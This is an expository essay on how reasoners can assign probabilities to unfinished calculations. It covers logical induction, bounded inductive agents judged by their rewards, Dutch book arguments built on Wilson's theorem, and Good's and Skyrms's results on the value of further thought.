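**Calibration.** Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 80 percent of the days for which they give an 80 percent chance of rain. Consider the statements in a sequence whose price on their own day lies between a and b, and suppose there are infinitely many of them. If the fraction that are true converges, it converges to a number between a and b. If it keeps moving up and down, it still comes back to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often. (The exact theorem gives statements near a and b only partial weight, because strategies must be continuous.)

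Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A reasoner could give 0.8 to statements it knows to be true to balance a run of false ones. A stronger theorem rules this out in the long run, because it also covers any selection of statements that an efficient program can make using the prices. If the frequency of truth within the selection and the average price both converge, they have the same limit.

**Learning relations between statements.** Exactly one of the ten statements "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on must be true. Their prices on day n therefore add up to nearly 1 for large n. If they added up to 0.95, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and be certain of $1, without any idea which digit was correct. In general, if the axioms imply that exactly one of φ¹ₙ, …, φᵏₙ is true for each n, then

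Pₙ(φ¹ₙ) + … + Pₙ(φᵏₙ)

approaches 1. The theorem extends to other linear relations. For example, if exactly three of every seven statements are true, the seven prices come to add up to 3 even while nobody can tell which three to believe.

Today's price also approaches the reasoner's expectation of a later price, because traders could profit from a change that the reasoner already expected.

Prices can also express uncertainty about the prices themselves. For example, the day-n price of the statement "the price of this statement on day n will be below 0.8" approaches 0.8 as n grows. Each price is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit by predicting whether it will be slightly above or below. The algorithm that sets the prices is deterministic, but to a reasoner with limited resources, whether its next price falls below 0.8 can look like a chance event with probability 0.8.

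### How the price differs from a chance

Unlike Russell in his Othello program, Garrabrant and colleagues assume no distribution for the result of a calculation. Under their theorem about frequencies, if every efficient way of looking for a pattern in the digits of π fails, the price has to approach 0.1, because any other price would let a trader gain from the frequency alone. The theorem does not imply that the digits come from a random process with probability 0.1.

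The price can therefore be the same for a calculation and a chance event. A long series of real draws with probability 0.1 would almost certainly be pseudorandom in the sense above, so a reasoner who saw only the frequencies could not tell it from digits of π. The difference appears when the statements have known relations to others. Once the prices reflect the fact that a second run of the same program always repeats the first result instead of drawing a new one, the double ticket on a digit of π costs about ten cents, long before anyone knows the digit.

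A logical inductor treats computations as random in only one of the three senses. It assigns probabilities to their results but does not assume a known distribution or independent runs. This supports part of Critch and Krueger's contrast with earlier models, but giving repeated runs the same answer is not unique to logical inductors, since Halpern and Pass's model does so too. Their more distinctive feature is a theory of how a probability such as 0.1 can come from experience with similar questions.

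The reasoner's starting point is still partly arbitrary. The order of the list sets each trader's weight, much as a prior sets the weight a statistician gives each hypothesis before seeing data. Two programmers who list the traders differently will get different prices at first. The theorems guarantee only that these differences stop mattering for the patterns the theorems cover.

### What the theorems leave out

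All of these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion. For example, it would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to zero. The criterion therefore cannot show that 0.1 is a better price than 0.8 on a particular day for a claim about the millionth digit of π.

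The theorems describe the price of statement n on day n, but an efficient program can also list statements faster, either two a day or in batches that grow as a fixed power of n. The prices eventually keep up with these faster lists too, though that may take a very long time.

No general formula can say how long to wait. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every statement and every margin, a day after which the price of the statement would stay within that margin of 1 if the statement was provable. A program could then find out whether any statement φ is provable by running two searches at once:

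1. It looks for a proof of φ. If φ is provable, this search succeeds.
2. It looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the formula gives, on which the price of φ is still too low. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below 1, so this search succeeds.

One of the searches would always end with a correct answer. But no program can determine for every statement whether it is provable from axioms as strong as those of arithmetic, so no such formula exists. This applies to every possible logical inductor, not just the particular algorithm. It also helps explain Critch and Krueger's remark that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. An estimate could still exist for some restricted class of tasks, but the theory does not provide one.

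The algorithm is far too slow to use. To test one set of prices, the algorithm as described has to check the combined trader's gain in every relevant world, and thirty unrelated statements already allow about a billion combinations of true and false. It may have to test an enormous number of price sets before it finds one that works. Calling it a bounded reasoner is somewhat odd, since its traders must run quickly but it has no time limit for setting prices. Restricting the traders further, for instance to strategies they can compute in about n² steps, would allow a faster inductor, but one protected against fewer strategies.

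Garrabrant and colleagues do not dispute this, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In the shorter version of the paper, they argue that practical systems will rely on rules of thumb and approximations, and will be easier to make reliable if researchers can relate them to an algorithm that behaves well in principle. Physicists use idealised models in a similar way. The comparison works only if someone can show how close a practical system comes to the ideal, which theorems about the limit do not show.

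Logical induction also provides no method for choosing what to compute. The algorithm prices more and more statements, whether or not any decision depends on them. A chess player with one minute left needs to know which position to analyse, and Russell and Wefald designed their theory for that problem. In principle, the player could use an inductor's prices as the probabilities in Russell and Wefald's formula. But computing those prices would take much longer than analysing the positions, so the player would gain nothing.

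No method of this kind can have every desirable feature. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner should become certain of a general law, such as "this program never stops", as the examples it has seen approach the full set. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also have coherent beliefs in the limit. If a program never stops but the axioms cannot prove it, a logical inductor always leaves some probability that the program will eventually stop. The inductor does come to expect that the program will not stop within any computable time limit.

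### Later work

Researchers trying other ways of assigning probabilities to calculations still use logical induction as a reference point. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) compares a logical inductor to online learning, in which a program gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The paper instead seeks an estimator that derives its numbers from arguments about the particular quantity being estimated. It builds on a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues that an estimator should presume two expressions are independent unless it has an argument to the contrary.

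On that principle, a first estimate of the probability that two different remote digits of π are both 7 would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and an argument connecting the digits would change the estimate. This approach could make it easier to see why a probability has the value it does. A logical inductor's price comes from the combined trades of many programs, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that its way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent".

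*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, more cautiously describes it as one answer to the question of how to give probabilities to statements that an agent has not yet proved or disproved. The question arises there from work on agents that can read each other's programs. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate with it. If its computing power is limited, it can search for a proof only within its budget, and it cannot act on strong evidence that falls short of proof. A logical inductor could give "the other agent will cooperate" a price of 0.9, but the agent would still need a rule for turning that price into a choice.

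## Judging a reasoner by the rewards it collects: bounded inductive rationality

An agent can choose badly if it uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate what each option would pay and then takes the option with the highest estimate, because it never finds out what the other options would have paid. Suppose an agent chooses every day between $5 and $10, and a rich trader's bets keep the market's estimate for taking the $10 close to zero. The agent takes the $5. Bets on what happens if it takes the $10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a logical inductor has good beliefs about what would follow from impossible events.

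In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge an agent only by the rewards it actually collects. They do not use probabilities for mathematical statements.

### Estimates and promises

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each a finite list of options. At step t it chooses an option and estimates its reward as eₜ, then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

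A hypothesis is a program that does the same two things: it recommends an option and outputs a number, called its promise, for the reward the option will bring. The theory works with any list of hypotheses, such as all programs of up to eight megabytes. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly use the efficient ones, meaning programs whose running time at step t is at most some multiple of a chosen function g(t).

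A bounded rational inductive agent (an "inductive agent" for short) meets two requirements:

1. It does not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T steps may be positive for a while, but it must eventually stay below any positive number, however small.
2. It has evidence against every hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. The agent rejects a hypothesis at step t if the promise is higher than eₜ. If it does this infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis by taking the recommended option at some steps. The total of reward minus promise over these tests is the hypothesis's record, and at the steps where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

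Oesterheld and colleagues summarise this as testing every efficient hypothesis infinitely often and following those whose predicted rewards materialise. Strictly, the agent need not test a hypothesis whose predicted reward exceeds the agent's own estimate only finitely often. For example, if the options are a sure 1/3 and a sure 2/3, an agent that expects 2/3 never has to test the advice to take the 1/3.

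Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses. If it always estimates 1 instead, it never rejects anything, because no promise can be higher. To meet both requirements, the agent must raise its estimates to match every promise that holds up, and then earn the rewards it estimates.

This resolves the choice between $5 and $10. If the two amounts count as rewards of 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of 1. An agent that kept taking the $5 and estimating 0.5 would reject this hypothesis every day, so the agent would have to test it. Every test would yield exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record would stay at zero instead of falling.

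The promises are necessary because an agent that compared only average rewards could favor a worse hypothesis if it tested that hypothesis on more rewarding problems. Suppose the agent may choose 0.2 or 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 or 0.9 on even days. One policy always takes the larger number, while another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy on odd days and the second on even days, they average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. But the first policy can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days. Both promises hold whenever the agent tests the policy, so the agent must eventually expect 0.9 on even days.

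### A repeated bet on π

Suppose that at each step t the agent can take a sure 0.3 or bet on a binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if digit number 2ᵗ is a 1 and nothing otherwise. The digit's position doubles at each step, so computing every digit soon takes too long.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 0.3. The option always yields exactly 0.3, so the hypothesis's record is zero on any set of tests, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore settle at 0.3 or above, and its average reward must reach 0.3, a requirement it could meet by always taking the sure option.

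Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. An agent that kept estimating 0.3 would reject this hypothesis at every step and would have to test it infinitely often. If half the digits are 1s, and the agent cannot pick out steps where 1s are rarer, the tests pay 0.5 on average. The hypothesis's record then rises by about 0.01 per test, but the rejections would be justified only if it fell without limit. So the agent's estimates must eventually reach 0.49. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimates must rise to 0.5 in the limit.

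Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward has to reach 0.5 too. If it takes the sure option a fraction f of the time, it averages

0.3f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 − 0.2f,

so f must shrink towards zero. The agent ends up taking the bet almost every time. If the sure option paid 0.6 instead, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take that almost every time.

The agent earns more if the list of hypotheses includes a fast program that predicts the digits. When the digit is a 1, this program recommends the bet and promises a reward of 1. When the digit is a 0, it recommends the sure option and promises 0.3. Following its recommendations always yields the promised reward, so the agent must match those rewards in the long run. The agent's average reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

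An imperfect rule can also help. Suppose a rule is right 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are unpredictable. The bet pays 0.8 on average when the rule predicts a 1 and 0.2 when it predicts a 0, so the agent should bet only when the rule predicts a 1 and otherwise take the 0.3. It then averages 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. A rule that is right 60 percent of the time doesn't help here, because the bet pays 0.4 on average even when the rule predicts a 0, which is still more than 0.3.

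### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by giving a procedure that holds an auction among the hypotheses at every step:

1. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. At step n, the procedure pays an allowance into every account, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i.
2. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
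4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever it wins an auction. Suppose one recommends an option with a certain reward of 0.3 but promises 0.8, and the next highest bid is 0.49. If it starts with 5 in its account, it wins ten auctions and then can't outbid 0.49 again until its allowance has built up.

No account can fall below zero, so the total of the winning bids exceeds the total of the rewards by at most the allowances paid so far. With the allowance above, these payments come to about 12.3 over the first thousand steps, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 per step on average. Over the first million steps, that bound falls to about 0.00002.

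The procedure also meets the requirement about evidence. When the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis must have less in its account than it promises, and so less than 1. But the total of its allowances grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. So if the agent rejects it infinitely often, its total losses in tests must also grow without limit.

This can take a very long time. Suppose the hypothesis for the sure 0.3 comes first on the list, the one for the π bet comes tenth, and the others never win. The tenth hypothesis needs more than 0.3 in its account to win its first auction, which takes about six trillion steps at this rate of allowance. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would shorten the wait to about 250 steps. But the limit on average overestimation after a thousand steps would rise from 0.012 to about 0.10, because the larger allowances would also let bad hypotheses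 be tested more often.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, because it can add them gradually and run a finite number at each step. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to t², an agent can run in time proportional to t² log t, or even less if a slower-growing factor replaces the logarithm. This is far less time than a logical inductor needs to search for its prices.

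An inductive agent needs some more time than its hypotheses are allowed. If it could run within the same time limit, one of them could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent won't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but could never test it.

### Lotteries and calculations

The π example is a case of a general theorem, which uses a definition of pseudorandomness much like the one in logical induction. An option's payoffs are pseudorandom with means μₜ if the average of payoff minus μₜ approaches zero over every infinite set of steps that a program can pick out in advance within a given time limit. The program can use anything the agent has learned by then, including hints in an option's description, such as a note giving the trillionth digit of π.

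Suppose that at every step the agent has an option of this kind, and that an efficient program can identify the option and compute μₜ. Then the agent's average reward in the long run is at least the average of the μₜ. The time limit in the definition must be long enough to cover the agent's own computation, because the agent's choice of when to test is one way of picking out steps. The digits must therefore be unpredictable to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, which have slightly less computing time.

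Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result for real lotteries, whose payoffs are independent random draws with means μₜ. With probability 1, the agent earns at least the average of these means. Both proofs use a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises slightly less than its mean, and show that the hypothesis's record must rise over any infinite set of tests. This follows from the law of large numbers for real lotteries, and from the unproved assumption of pseudorandomness for the digits of π.

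So the agent comes to value both a coin toss and a digit of π at 0.5 because bets of each kind pay 0.5 on average whenever it tests them. The theorem about digits does not involve chance, because it concerns a single fixed series of payoffs. Critch and Krueger's objection to probabilities for unfinished computations therefore does not apply here. An estimate of 0.5 is a forecast of the reward, and the theory does not require the agent to have any belief about the digit.

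### Several agents playing a game

In game theory, a folk theorem shows that players who meet repeatedly can settle into a wide range of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove one for two inductive agents that play the same game at every step. Each agent's moves are its options, and its payoffs are its rewards.

A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move, whatever the other player does. Each agent earns at least this much on average in the long run. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of inductive agents comes as close to that pattern as one likes.

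In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 0.7 and mutual defection gives each 0.3, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees 0.3, so the theorem allows agents that almost always cooperate. Roughly, the proof constructs two agents that both estimate 0.6 and cooperate in 95 percent of rounds, for an average reward of at least 0.665. They use the remaining rounds for tests, and whenever one agent runs a test, the other defects.

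A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 receives only 0.3 in each of these tests, so its record falls by 0.7 each time. In an ordinary round, defecting would have earned the promised 1, but the agent never tests the hypothesis then. The agents therefore cooperate without any concern for retaliation, since each tries only to maximise its present reward. By contrast, several well-known learning methods always end in mutual defection here, including those that minimise regret, the shortfall compared with what other choices would have earned.

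The theorem shows that inductive agents can cooperate, but other pairs of them defect almost all the time. The guarantee can also be very weak. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, every fixed move can lose, so the maximin payoff is zero. The theorem therefore allows a pair of inductive agents in which one loses nine games out of ten.

### Rewards for options not taken

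Researchers who study bandit problems usually judge a learner by its regret, which requires knowing what rewards it would have received from the options it didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where no deterministic agent can keep its regret low. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on that problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have given 0.5 more. An inductive agent learns to take the first option, because the hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.5 never fails a test.

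An agent could reduce its regret by choosing at random if the other option's payoff did not depend on the random draw. Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of rational choice should not require agents to randomize, partly because an agent may have no independent source of randomness.

Regret is also hard to measure because, as Babichenko (2026) points out in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, it can't be calculated from observed results alone. The paper considers a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees the results of the government's choices, but sees those of the opposition's proposals only when they match the government's choices. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed.

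If both sides choose at the same time, a suitable scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in the long run, but if one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule can do so in general. Even when identification is possible, Babichenko proves that with two options no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring. A government could achieve half by choosing at random. An inductive agent is in a better position than the public in this model, because it can test a hypothesis by following its recommendation and observing the reward.

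### Single decisions, tests and ruin

The requirements concern only the long run, so an agent can do anything for its first million steps and still meet them. They do not determine the odds at which someone should bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could do so in practice.

Testing also reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the sure option gives a reward of 0.6, and a hypothesis recommends the π bet and predicts a reward of 0.9. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis forever, losing an average of 0.1 each time. It can make the tests so rare that the average loss per step shrinks to zero, but the total loss has no upper limit.

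The argument for testing depends on the agent being able to recover from a bad choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.9 today but leaves the agent with only worthless options afterwards. An inductive agent may take it, because only the immediate reward counts in the theory. From then on, the agent can estimate 0, receive 0 and meet both requirements perfectly, and any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward will fail its tests. The theorems guarantee that the agent does well with the options it has, without accounting for those it has destroyed.

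Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality could in principle handle such a case. It moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who looks for the program that will do best on a given machine. A designer who foresaw the trap could choose a program that avoids it. But finding the best program is hard in general, whereas the auction works for any series of decision problems.

### Compared with logical induction

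A logical inductor prices every mathematical statement, even those nobody will ever bet on. If the agent declines a bet on a digit, the inductor can still learn from the digit once the theorem prover has computed it. Its prices also become coherent in the long run. At each step, an inductive agent gives an estimate only for the option it takes, and it can judge a hypothesis only by options it has taken. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger requirement could make its estimates coherent as an inductor's prices are. Unlike an inductor, their agent makes decisions and needs no theorem prover, and it runs almost as fast as the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that logical inductors and inductive agents are closely related, and conjecture that a logical inductor that sometimes chose its actions at random, or pseudorandomly, could be used to build an inductive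 agent.

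## Can beliefs about calculations obey the laws of probability?

An inductive agent gives an estimate only for the option it takes, so it may never have to compare its beliefs about two statements. A reasoner that gives probabilities to statements has to meet a stricter standard, because the laws of probability require equivalent statements to have the same probability at all times. Finding out that two statements are equivalent can take a lot of calculation.

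Savage raised this problem in 1967 and asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He was inclined to believe that any attempt would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. The main argument for keeping the laws of probability as they are is that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who breaks them.

### A Dutch book from two prices

Let n be a large whole number, and consider two statements about it:

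- A: n is prime.
- B: n divides (n − 1)! + 1, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1.

For n = 5 both statements are true, because 5 is prime and divides 4! + 1 = 25. For n = 6 both are false, because 6 is not prime and does not divide 5! + 1 = 121. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1771 that A and B are equivalent for every n above 1, a result known as Wilson's theorem.

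Suppose a reasoner who has never seen the theorem gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. A bookmaker sells the reasoner a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents and buys a $1 ticket on B from the reasoner for 30 cents. Both trades are fair by the reasoner's probabilities. The table shows the reasoner's gain or loss in each case the reasoner considers possible.

| Is A true? | Is B true? | Ticket on A, bought for $0.60 | Ticket on B, sold for $0.30 | Total |
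|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +$0.40 | −$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| No | No | −$0.60 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Yes | No | +$0.40 | +$0.30 | +$0.70 |
| No | Yes | −$0.60 | −$0.70 | −$1.30 |

Wilson's theorem rules out the last two rows, so the reasoner is certain to lose 30 cents.

The two probabilities are also less accurate than they could be. MacFie cites a theorem that, for any of a wide class of scoring rules, a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when some other set would score better in every outcome. One such rule adds up the squared errors. Giving 0.45 to both statements would have lowered the total from 0.65 to 0.605 if n is prime, and from 0.45 to 0.405 if n is composite.

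The bookmaker can be sure of winning only if he knows that A and B are equivalent. Otherwise he has to allow for the third row, where he loses 70 cents. So to place these bets safely, he must have done reasoning that the reasoner has not.

Even with equal prices, the reasoner can lose money to someone who has tested n, just as they can to the bookmaker who has computed the millionth digit of π. Such a person can profit from any price except the correct one, 0 or 1. Since every other price is vulnerable, the loss shows that the reasoner lacked a fact and doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

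Unequal prices are still worse in one respect, because a bookmaker can exploit them for every n with one general theorem, whereas he has to test each number to exploit equal prices. It is reasonable to want a reasoner to avoid the traps that are easier to set, even if it cannot avoid them all.

### Limiting the bookmaker

A fairer test would give the bookmaker no more computing power than the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues recount that Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker Dutch book test, hoping that a reasoner who is hard to exploit would also reason well. The logical induction criterion is a test of this kind, but it constrains a reasoner only in the long run.

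Limiting the bookmaker to a fixed number of steps, say 1,000, does not stop him from winning whenever the prices of A and B differ. He needs only a few steps to run a program that sells a ticket on the higher-priced one and buys a ticket on the other. Choosing this program relies on Wilson's theorem, but the work of proving the theorem does not count towards the 1,000 steps.

The limit must therefore cover finding the bets as well as placing them. One way is to call a reasoner's prices faulty only if the reasoner could have found the losing bets itself within its budget. Prices of 0.6 and 0.3 are then acceptable until the reasoner has had enough time to prove Wilson's theorem.

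### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

Hacking reached a similar conclusion in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) by asking which possibilities a Dutch book argument should include. The usual argument includes only logical possibilities. Hacking proposed including everything that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. A reasoner who does not know Wilson's theorem has four possibilities to consider, and the two bets make a profit in one of them, so accepting the bets is not irrational.

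The formula ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's law, is true whether p and q are true or false. A student who has just learned to check such formulas with a truth table may reasonably be unsure of it at first, and can become more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true.

Hacking's approach also lets logical learning work like ordinary learning. Suppose the reasoner gives the four rows of the betting table probabilities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05, so that A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.3. When it learns Wilson's theorem, it crosses out the last two rows and scales up the others to add up to 1. Both statements then have a probability of 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, so unequal prices would now be a mistake.

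This approach is too lenient. Someone who refuses to think never rules anything out, so hardly any bet can show that they are irrational. The approach also does not settle what probability to assign before a proof arrives, which is Garrabrant and colleagues' complaint about similar proposals.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal deals with a different part of the problem. Scientists often gain confidence in a theory when they discover that it explains a fact they already knew. The philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out that standard probability theory leaves no room for this, because if a fact E already has a probability of 1, learning E cannot change the probability of a theory H. Garber added statements such as "H implies E" to the list of statements to which the reasoner assigns probabilities.

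In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey explains and extends Garber's idea. Discovering the implication supports H if the implication was more likely to hold with H true than with H false. Suppose Newton gave his theory of gravity a probability of 0.2, and thought the probability that it implied the known facts about the tides was 0.8 if it was true and 0.2 if it was false. Deriving those facts from the theory would raise its probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5.

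Implying a correct result can also count against a theory. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that implies the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. The most likely explanation is that the theory contradicts itself, since a contradictory theory implies everything.

Garber links the new statements to the old ones with one rule: if H is true and H implies E, then E is true. This rule can be enough for a logical discovery to support a theory. Suppose Newton gave his theory a probability of 0.2. He was unsure whether it said anything definite about the tides, and gave this a probability of 0.5 whether or not the theory was true. A true theory cannot imply a falsehood, so the probability that the theory is true and implies the truth about the tides is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If he gave an overall probability of 0.3 to the theory implying the truth about the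 tides, discovering that it does would raise the theory's probability from 0.2 to 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

Garber's reasoner doesn't have to know every truth of arithmetic, but it must still recognise every truth that depends only on words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". It must be certain of Peirce's law before drawing up the law's truth table. It must also be certain of truths of this kind that contain 30 basic statements, whose truth tables have more than a billion rows. Recognising all such truths is too hard for a bounded reasoner.

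In 2004 Gaifman suggested applying the laws of probability only within a limited set of statements that the reasoner is considering. The reasoner then has to respect the logical connections between those statements, but can ignore other connections until it needs them. Widening the set may bring in a connection that forces the reasoner to revise its probabilities.

In an example from Jeffrey, someone gives one statement a probability of 0.3 and another a probability of 0.8. These obey the laws of probability as long as the probability that both statements are true lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If the person then proves that the statements are incompatible, at least one of the two probabilities must fall, because they add up to 1.1 and the probabilities of incompatible statements can't add up to more than 1.

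The original probabilities do not fix how far the person's beliefs should move. If the person had not assigned a probability to both statements being true, the usual rule for learning could leave the probability of the first anywhere from 0 to about 0.22, and that of the second anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.78. Obeying the laws within a small set of statements therefore does not determine how a reasoner should revise its beliefs when the set grows.

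Even a small set of beliefs can be hard to check against the laws of probability. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 1 to each of a hundred conditions built from "and", "or" and "not". These probabilities obey the laws only if all the conditions can be true together. Finding out whether they can is NP-hard, so a bounded reasoner may be unable to tell whether its own beliefs break the laws.

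### Expected future belief

A reasoner can more easily check whether it expects its own probabilities to move in a particular direction. Suppose it considers it possible that tomorrow, after further thought, it will give a statement q a probability of r. If it regards that thought as a way of learning, its present probability for q, on the assumption that tomorrow's will be r, should be r. Averaging over all the values that tomorrow's probability might take gives

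Pr(q) = E[Pr_f(q)],

where Pr_f is the reasoner's final probability, after the thought. Philosophers often call the rule reflection. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, calls it condition M and applies it to pure thought as well as observation.

A game program can break the rule if it searches to a shallow depth and misses the opponent's best defences. Suppose it gives a move a 0.60 probability of winning, but according to its records, a deeper search raises such estimates to 0.70 in 30 percent of cases and lowers them to 0.50 in the rest. The expected estimate after a deeper search is then 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56, which is 0.04 below the current one.

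If the program bets at its current scores and also believes its records, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it with three trades:

1. Today, the program buys a ticket that pays $1 if the move wins. It pays 60 cents.
2. Also today, the program sells a ticket that pays 20 cents if the deeper search gives 0.70. It receives 6 cents, which is a fair price for a probability of 0.3.
3. After the search, the program sells the first ticket back at its new score.

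If the new score is 0.70, the program has received 76 cents and paid 80. If the score is 0.50, it has received 56 cents and paid 60. It loses 4 cents in both cases.

This Dutch book is better evidence of a fault than the one based on Wilson's theorem. The bookmaker does not know whether the move wins or what the search will return. He uses only the program's own probabilities, which meets Skyrms's condition that the bookmaker in such arguments know no more than the agent. The program could have found the loss by averaging two numbers, and it can prevent the loss by lowering its score to 0.56 now. A program that keeps no records cannot make this correction, and anyone who has recorded its scores can win money from it on average.

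The correction is right only if the deeper search is more reliable. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe. He should not believe in advance that they are safe, because he does not regard hearing the song as a way of learning. Likewise, if a bug makes a program's deeper searches too pessimistic, the programmer should fix the bug and leave the present scores unchanged.

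A reasoner can also follow the rule and still have poor probabilities. For example, an agent might give a random number below 2^40 a probability of 0.5 of being prime, which is far above the true frequency. It still obeys the rule as long as it expects a test to return "prime" half the time.

### Is free calculation always worth having?

The rule determines whether a reasoner should welcome more thought. In 1967 Good published a short proof that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. Skyrms notes that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that result. Then

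Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The left side is the value of seeing the result before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who waits can still take the option they would have chosen now, whatever the result is.

Skyrms shows that the theorem carries over to pure thought if condition M holds. Suppose someone offers the game program a $1 ticket on its move for 55 cents. With the corrected score of 0.56, buying at once is worth 1 cent. If the program searches first, it will buy only if the score rises to 0.70. This has a 0.3 chance of happening and would make the ticket worth 15 cents more than its price, so searching first is worth 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 cents. The free search therefore adds 3.5 cents.

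If the program keeps the uncorrected score of 0.60, it estimates that buying at once is worth 5 cents and searching first is worth 4.5 cents. It will therefore turn down a free search, and would even pay up to half a cent to avoid one. More thinking can look harmful to a reasoner that breaks the rule merely because the thinking will correct an error.

The theorem also requires that the reasoner expect to use the result properly and that the calculation not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second requirement with a film in which Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is. The method of calculation must also be unbiased. A program that examined only the lines of play in which its favourite move succeeds would predictably raise that move's score and break condition M.

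Even free calculations can be harmful in a long series. If another one is always available and the decision can always wait, a reasoner that always does the next calculation will never act. Skyrms concludes that a reasoner must judge a plan of deliberation as a whole, including the possibility that it never leads to a decision.

Because the theorem concerns expectations, a sound calculation can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. Before the check for small factors, the bet on the licence plate 7614829 had an expected value of −34 cents, so a sensible person would have declined it. After the check, the bet looked worth taking, but it lost $1. If the friend picked numbers of this size at random, though, about 27 percent would pass the check, and running it before deciding whether to bet would gain about 38 cents per offer on average.

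Good's theorem also answers the complaint that Hacking excuses people who refuse to think. They can be criticized for their ignorance if, by their own probabilities, a calculation would have been worth more than the effort. A student who bets $100 against Peirce's law without filling in the four rows of its truth table has made a poor decision, but declining to check a formula with a billion rows may be reasonable. Logical omniscience remains a reasonable standard for an ideal reasoner who has no limits and can calculate without time or effort, because every useful calculation would then be worth doing.

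### A standard for a finite budget

These answers all require a reasoner to respect the logical connections it has found, but they don't specify which connections it should have found with a given amount of time and memory. MacFie proposes setting a limit on resources, considering only the methods that run within it, and preferring the one whose probabilities have the best average score. Each probability is then relative to that limit, just as an ordinary conditional probability is relative to evidence.

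This does not settle the case of A and B. Giving both statements the same probability whenever they appear together takes only a few steps, so the best method under almost any limit on steps will do so. But choosing that method requires Wilson's theorem, which the reasoner may not have had time to prove. MacFie leaves out the effort of finding the best method because counting it would start a regress like the one in metareasoning. Anyone who counted it would have to say where the regress stops, but leaving it out means expecting reasoners to use theorems they have not discovered.

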